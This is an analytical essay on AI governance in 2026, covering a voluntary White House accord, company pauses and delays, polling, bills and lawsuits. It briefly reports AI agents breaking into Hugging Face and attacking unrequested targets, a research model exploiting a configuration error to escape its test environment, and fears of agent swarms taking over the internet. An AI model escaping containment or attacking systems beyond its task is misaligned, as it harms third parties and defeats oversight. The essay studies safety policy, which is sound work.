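On 29 September 2026, after these incidents, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

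The government had been working towards an arrangement with the companies for some time. In August it met the largest of them at the White House to clarify how it would treat frontier models, but it kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). When the accord came out, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

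The accord calls for four layers of control at each company:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, and that stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too
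- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, so signing required fairly little of them. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord consists of procedures. The Seoul signatories had promised not to develop a model if they could not make it safe enough, but the accord's four layers neither repeat that promise nor define what level of danger would be too high. Over the same period, the companies' written promises to test, monitor and report became more detailed, while their promises to stop became weaker or disappeared.

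The signers also disagree about what should come next. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", and in November Amodei published principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic was already taking towards them. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and seemed to think the matter settled. Supporters of legislation can therefore use the accord as a first draft, while opponents can cite it as a reason not to legislate. Responsible Care was also used in both ways, and laws were still passed.

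The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the government's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some with them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the standards as internal. The accord is now more specific than it was in September, and journalists can easily see which companies miss the dates.

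The quality of the audits will be hard to judge, because each company hires its own auditor and the government has not published a level of safety for auditors to measure against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on the last day of the month.

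## Calls to slow AI, and whether the work slowed

A company can pass every audit of its procedures while building as fast as it can. Judging whether a call for a slowdown had any effect therefore requires knowing what the people who made it were building, and when they stopped and restarted.

### The pause nobody took

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had been released eight days earlier. The letter called for a pause that included all the important laboratories and that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety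 rules, which outside experts would audit.

The leading laboratories did not agree to pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, so it was apparently doing what the letter asked laboratories not to do. In April Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, though he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. For part of those six months, OpenAI did roughly what the letter asked, but it had not agreed to do so and presumably had its own reasons. To outsiders, this would have looked the same as a pause made out of fear, and later delays are hard to interpret for the same reason.

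Musk signed the letter, though thirteen days before it came out he had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada. He announced xAI publicly in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. This did not break the letter's terms, because the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had nothing close to that. But a newcomer gains when the leading companies pause, so his signature is weak evidence that he was willing to give anything up. The same doubt doesn't apply to signers like Bengio, who was not starting a rival company.

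In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research, but the letter also proposed shared rules and outside audits, which companies could have begun without a more capable model. More than three years later, the companies that signed the White House accord still had until the end of December 2026 to hire outside auditors.

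### What AI company employees asked for in July 2026

Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the 2023 letter, but all 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) worked at frontier AI companies. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

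They asked for much less than the 2023 signers had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, in case people needed to buy time. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not commit them to slowing down. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

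Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one showed each company that senior people at the others wanted to be able to slow down, not just that they were afraid. It did not specify how dangerous AI would have to become before they used the tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given country or internationally. Outsiders could check whether pacing had happened if they had a capability level and a date.

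### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI was the first of the leading companies to slow down that summer. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a model in development, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

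OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. This conditional promise led to a delay, but OpenAI still judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The delay was therefore at most 27 days, and perhaps much less, since OpenAI had given no earlier release date.

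OpenAI slowed its work more widely after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, as it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, after pretraining, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards it for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, but smaller runs went ahead. The company said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

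OpenAI now monitors many more of its models' actions during training and testing, and will keep doing so after the pause. It estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. If the company's computing power were fixed, it could do about 17 per cent less of that work. Over a year, that would amount to nearly nine weeks of lost work, much more than the two-week pause. The estimate varies a great deal between types of work, and OpenAI can buy more chips, so the real slowdown is probably smaller. Even so, permanent monitoring of this kind may slow a company more than a well-publicised pause.

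Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary changes a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case.

In August, Anthropic did not think it needed a similar pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than four weeks later, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

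OpenAI kept advancing despite its pauses. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that on the same day the company said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days later, and within five days of releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

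### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also pointed to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

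Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators but did not promise that day to delay any model.

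The evaluators matter for any slowdown because an outside auditor who looks only at finished models would be unlikely to notice a company secretly continuing its work. Amodei wants evaluators from organisations such as METR to examine how a company trains its models, check that it keeps its commitments and report incidents. He compares this to bank regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks.

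Rivals quickly endorsed the essay. Musk wrote "Dario is right" the day it appeared, according to Berkowitz, who noted that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and Hassabis also backed the proposal.

The day before the essay came out, Altman had already told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). In the following days he accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, but thought it worth accepting to keep people confident in American AI companies (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). He and Amodei both said that pacing did not mean stopping. Neither said how much development should slow, so each could endorse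 the idea without changing any particular plan.

OpenAI did stop training again within two weeks, but because of another accident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment on the weekend after the essay, despite security improvements since July. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October, after a pause of about a month, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming frontier training. Internal use of its most advanced models also resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

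OpenAI's pauses count as restraint, but they are weaker evidence that the company is acting on Altman's call to pace development. A company whose models repeatedly get into other people's computers has strong legal and commercial reasons to fix the problem, whatever its chief executive thinks about superintelligence. Agreeing to pace development means being willing to wait even when nothing has just gone wrong.

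### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

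Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models.

The company will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days. The law would also bar companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

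The better a company's new model is at research, the more a waiting period slows the company. Suppose research goes 20 per cent faster with the new model. During a 14-day wait, the researchers keep using the old model and lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at their former speed. During the legal wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 12 to 18 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 14 days during the shorter wait and 60 to 90 during the longer one. A fixed wait therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up its own development fastest, which is when Amodei most wants them to slow down.

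OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A limit on superintelligence may one day require a large sacrifice, but developers can support it and still build at full speed until then.

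### Why faster progress does not settle the matter

The models released in November gave no sign of a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, and Epoch reported on 17 November that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

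Epoch had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate it would have risen by about 2.6 points in the 67 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. It rose by 5 points, nearly twice as much. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and any index of this kind is somewhat imprecise, but progress at the frontier had clearly not slowed.

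Fable 5.2 could not have shown the effect of a delay that began in the month of its release. Pretraining a large model can take months, and the company then needs more time for reinforcement learning and safety tests. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Companies may work faster now, but if Anthropic needs three months for pretraining and three for the later work, a run that starts on 1 January instead of 20 November will produce a model in early July instead of late May. Customers would then not notice the delay until the middle of 2027. Amodei estimated in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet between March and September of that year, so even the delayed model could arrive while he thinks the danger is growing.

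The effects of OpenAI's pauses might have shown sooner, because reinforcement learning comes later in the process. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than five weeks after training resumed. OpenAI may have finished most of the work before the pause, or the model might have come out in October without it. Nobody outside the company can tell without knowing the original schedule.

Test scores are also a poor way to judge whether a company has slowed down. Amodei wrote in September that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. If AI is speeding up research, the frontier could move faster than it did last year and still more slowly than it would have otherwise. He may well be right, but then no score could prove that a company had failed to slow down. The plans that companies give up are better evidence, and OpenAI's record on these is mixed. In October 2025 it set goals of building an automated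 research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. It met the first goal on time. In September 2026, while its chief scientist was warning about maximum speed, it kept the March 2028 date.

### How much is six weeks?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He compares it with the gaps between competitors, saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

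| Compared with | Length | Six weeks as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A two-month gap between American rivals | About 9 weeks | 69% |
| A three-month gap between American rivals | 13 weeks | 46% |
| A six-month lead over China | 26 weeks | 23% |
| A twelve-month lead over China | 52 weeks | 12% |
| The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research | 52 to 104 weeks | 6% to 12% |

Six weeks is a long time for a company worried about its rivals. Fable 5.2 alone held the top score on Epoch's index for about a week before GPT-6.2 Astra caught up, so Anthropic is giving up several times the length of its latest clear lead. The best score usually rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, but at the rate between September and November it would rise by about 3.

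Six weeks is very little time for somebody worried about alignment. Anthropic would have to accept about nine such delays to gain a year, and even then only if delaying one training run delayed everything else by the same amount. Lifland's group evidently thinks it does not, since it estimated the effect on the full automation of AI research at two or three days. This is presumably because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the models they have, and its competitors have not stopped.

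So the delay could be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still, by itself, make the world almost no safer. Its main value would be as a signal, or as an example for other companies.

### A costly signal or a convenient one

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether an opportunist would have made the same delay. One commenter, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have switched its computers to the later stages of training anyway. Another, Heather A. Cam, found the timing suspicious because the delay would end around when the new US Congress took its seats.

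Archimedes's suggestion is the more serious of the two. When a pretraining run is late, Anthropic can use the training cluster for reinforcement learning on its current models or to serve customers. It had also released the best model in the world three weeks before the announcement, so few customers would have been impatient for a successor. Tighter security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from thieves as well as the public from harm. Responsible Care also seems to have worked best where it protected the companies' own plants.

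The congressional timing matters less, because the delay would set Anthropic back just as much even if it hoped to impress legislators. The announcement also can't have helped sell the company's shares, at least to the public, because it came 11 days after they began trading.

Other commenters doubted that Anthropic would fake a pause. Jacob Young thought somebody inside would expose it, and a commenter called Afterimage thought the company would lose people's trust for a very small gain. They are probably right, given how openly Anthropic's staff have criticised its plans. But the delay could be both genuine and convenient. Executives who sincerely want to slow down will naturally do so when it hurts their company least, and outsiders then can't tell how much they would give up at a worse moment.

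The movement of staff is more persuasive than the delay. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, pointed to it as one of several sacrifices in the essay. Some of the pretraining team may have had less to do while the run was on hold, but Anthropic also took people from reinforcement learning and from running its models, and those teams should have been busy. A company that cared only about its competitive position would have kept them where they were.

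Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, notes that Amodei wants other companies to delay too, and asks whether any will. Dearnaley observes that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn. Its two pauses in training, of two weeks and about a month, add up to roughly six weeks. Anthropic's delay is therefore less of a sacrifice than it looks, because its main rival had just been held up for a similar time. OpenAI could also claim to have done its share already. But the two companies have not agreed to slow down, and OpenAI lost its time because its models escaped.

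### What to look for in 2027

The best evidence would come from Anthropic's embedded evaluators, if the company lets them publish it. They could find out when engineers had originally planned to start the pretraining run, whether the chips and data were ready in November, and how the company used the chips instead. If everything was ready and Anthropic held back anyway, the delay was a real sacrifice. If the company was still waiting for chips, or had always planned to spend December on reinforcement learning, it gave up much less than Amodei implied.

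How the delay ends will also matter. Anthropic said it was waiting for better security and alignment, so it should be able to say in January what has improved. If it starts on the first available date without saying what it checked, that would suggest it was only waiting for the date. Postponing again would be strong evidence of sincerity, especially if a rival had just released a better model. So would keeping the 100 employees in safety work after pretraining begins. If most of them were back in their old teams by spring, the transfer would look more like a way to use staff during a quiet period.

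The 14-day wait will face a similar test when Anthropic next trains a model that advances the frontier. The company calls the wait experimental, which makes it easy to drop. Keeping to it would show little commitment if Anthropic were comfortably ahead, and much more if OpenAI had just overtaken it.

We could conclude that Anthropic had set an example only if another company postponed a run that was ready to start, without an accident forcing it to, and said for how long. If several companies did this by the end of 2027, a safety norm would be starting to form, particularly if journalists and employees complained about the companies that didn't. More endorsements would not be enough, since Amodei already had endorsements within a day of his September essay.

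Epoch's index could reveal an industry-wide slowdown but probably not a single delay, which would change the score by only 1.6 points, too little to notice. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach 188 in November 2027. It would reach 181 by then at half that speed, and about 201 at the speed of autumn 2026. A score near 181 would suggest that something had slowed the frontier, though the cause could be a shortage of chips rather than deliberate pacing. If the score were near 201 instead, any pacing would have been too weak to offset the speedup from using AI to develop AI.

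OpenAI's public goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 offers a simpler check. The company's leaders have said that AI research is moving too fast to be safe. If they postpone the goal while they still have the means to meet it, and cite the danger as their reason, they will be giving up something they had publicly said they wanted.

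## How warnings have changed opinion, laws and lawsuits

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to slow down. Voters, lawmakers or judges can take away some of that choice by acting on what the companies have said about the danger.

### What Americans told pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) chose "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in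 ten adults in the same poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, which is the reason American builders give most often for not slowing down.

Quinnipiac University asked that month, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). With the wording "could potentially", even somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may sensibly be concerned. When a different poll asked 3,008 registered voters in early summer whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 27 per cent thought so (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

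Poll results can depend on how respondents are recruited as well as on how questions are worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and leaves out every poll that people can sign up for themselves. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 per cent did when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel. Quinnipiac's March poll on AI reached 1,397 adults by ringing random telephone numbers. All five surveys in Roser's comparison found more people negative about AI than positive.

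### Did the companies' warnings cause the concern?

AI leaders' warnings may have changed public opinion, but the following evidence does not establish that they did. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) took a Politico poll from September as a sign that most Americans believed what AI leaders were telling them. The timing of another poll also fits. The day before AP-NORC began its interviews, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that Altman and Amodei had urged world leaders to work together on governing AI.

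But much of the concern is older than that. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked again in late September, after the loudest warnings so far, the figure was 53 per cent. The warnings may have changed people's views on extinction without changing what they expected from AI in daily life. But if the warnings had caused general alarm about AI, the September figure should have been higher.

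A poll taken at one moment can't separate the effect of the executives' statements on public opinion from the effects of other events and worries in the same months. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) lists the summer's break-ins by AI models alongside those statements. People were also worried about their jobs and about data centres.

The split between left and right is another reason to doubt that warnings caused the rise in worry. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who worried that AI might end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov uses the kind of panel that Roser avoids, but a constant bias would not produce this divergence. Conservatives could read the same warnings as liberals,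 so either the warnings persuaded only liberals or something more partisan was at work.

A better test would use a survey that was already under way when Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Pollsters could compare the people they happened to interview just before the essay appeared with those they interviewed just after. Interviewing the same people before and after would be better still.

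In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. At least 47 per cent must therefore fear what these leaders warn of while distrusting them. Some of these people may think that executives tell the truth when it is unwelcome, and others presumably got their fear from other sources.

The concern has had little effect on how people rank political issues. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, concluded that talk of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation and that people respond more to nearer harms such as losing work. By the end of September 71 per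 cent of Americans preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). People who express that preference in a poll may still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement said it would draw attention away from harms AI was already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing afterwards which results to count.

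Participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. Other participants saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

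The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the ratings for immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings too, by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

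One result did hint at a small distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

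So reading five headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias, but that tests a rather weak version of the critics' claim. The participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years. The critics were also mostly worried about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, money and expertise. Comparing committee calendars and research budgets before and after 2023 would help show whether extinction risk had crowded anything out.

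Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who gave the warning. Neither did *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Nate Soares, whose institute campaigns against building superintelligence and sells no AI. An older experiment suggests that the speaker's interests should matter a lot. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, about how much power courts should have. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

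With AI, people disagree about whether a warning helps or hurts the company. Someone who thinks it frightens customers away will trust it more when it comes from a chief executive, while someone who thinks it advertises a powerful product will discount it. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same sentence about extinction, attributing it at random to a chief executive or a university professor, and telling half of each group that the company was about to sell shares.

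### What lawmakers did with the warnings

Lawmakers began quoting AI executives' words back to them in May 2023. At a hearing that produced no law, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman his own 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of its effect on jobs.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a safety bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener replied that the bill only asked the large laboratories to do what they had "already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. Companies had promised this at the White House and in Seoul, so they could object to the bill's details but not easily to its aim. This tactic, known as rhetorical entrapment, partly worked. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed the milder SB 53.

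Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader law in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The libertarian magazine argues that the list of traits already covers existing models. Congress has not passed the bill. Sanders had often used executives' forecasts against their industry, and in 2025 he repeatedly cited Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs.

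Because of the warnings, the bill's sponsors no longer have to convince people who trust the builders' judgement that the danger is real. The warnings help the sponsors much less in arguing for a ban as the remedy. Amodei can say that AI might kill everyone and still oppose the ban, because he also rejects a pause.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. The companies would find this ban harder to dismiss, because more than a thousand of their employees had warned in July about automating AI research. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants a federal law to include shared ways of tracking progress towards recursive self-improvement. The company also promised to support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Yet it plans to have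 an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and lawmakers could ask whether it would give up that plan or its promise.

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of Americans put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, and that 86 per cent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Support for a complete halt is lower. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

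So far, lawmakers have had more success writing laws based on the companies' promises than on their warnings. A promise describes conduct a company has already accepted, and lawmakers can copy it into a bill almost word for word. But such a law requires little more than the companies were already doing.

### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging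 Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Foreseeability matters because negligence law requires people to take reasonable care against harms that a sensible person would foresee. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which people must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round of tests has a 2 per cent chance of causing a break-in that would cost other people $50 million, and that better isolation costing $400,000 would halve the chance. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $500,000, so a careful company would pay for it. If the company had good reason to think the chance was only 0.2 per cent, the precaution would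 prevent an expected loss of only $50,000, and skipping it would be reasonable.

An earlier warning can help a plaintiff show that the company knew about the higher risk, and courts generally let one side use the other's statements against it. But the warning has to be about the kind of harm in the lawsuit. Altman's signature under a sentence on extinction is weak evidence that OpenAI knew agents were likely to get out of a particular test. The hacking thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are more relevant, and so are the internal safety warnings that its executives reportedly dismissed months before the break-ins. For the same reason, whatever OpenAI wrote about the July incident would be more useful in a case about the agents that escaped in September.

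Admitting a danger is also different from admitting carelessness. Surgeons and airlines do dangerous things, and courts ask whether they took enough care. The AI companies can answer that somebody less careful would have built the technology anyway, but their leaders have made this answer harder to give. According to ABC News, Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which a plaintiff could use as a strong reply.

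Following common practice may not protect a company either. In 1932 Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few other tugs did at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device. A court that followed his reasoning could treat OpenAI's constant monitoring of its models, or Anthropic's embedded evaluators, as evidence of what reasonable care requires of other AI companies. Rivals that didn't take a precaution one company had adopted voluntarily would then risk liability, which would be a strong way to enforce a safety norm.

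The Public Citizen suit is harder to win than California's because it concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Under the state's main law on unfair practices, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves. Even if they can, a judge would have to decide that the harm from frontier AI outweighs its usefulness and then supervise a halt to a large part of an industry. Judges are usually reluctant to do that without a legislature's support. California's suit concerns a break-in that has already happened and has an identifiable victim, so it seems much more likely to lead to a ruling on what builders should have foreseen.

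### Could lawsuits teach builders to say less?

If a company's warnings are used as evidence in lawsuits, its lawyers will presumably advise it to give fewer. That would be bad for everyone else, because the companies know the most about what their models can do.

Staying silent may not be safer, though. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Zuckerberg opposed the September calls for a slowdown, but the nonprofits sued Meta along with the other companies. The cigarette companies publicly denied for decades what their own research showed, and in 2006 a federal judge found that this was fraud. Publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, must also tell investors about serious risks to the business.

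Companies are more likely to keep warning in general terms but give fewer specifics. An executive might still say that AI could be catastrophic but stop giving probabilities or dates. Inside the company, lawyers might ask safety researchers to raise their worries by phone instead of in writing. That would do more damage than a chief executive's silence, because worried employees use written objections to make managers explain their decisions.

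Hospitals have faced a similar problem, as doctors long avoided admitting mistakes for fear of being sued. The University of Michigan's hospitals then began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the care had been poor, and Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of new lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so openness may explain only part of the drop, but it evidently did not cause the surge in lawsuits that lawyers had feared. The hospitals also apologised and paid, so an AI company that warns of a danger and does nothing about it can't expect the same leniency.

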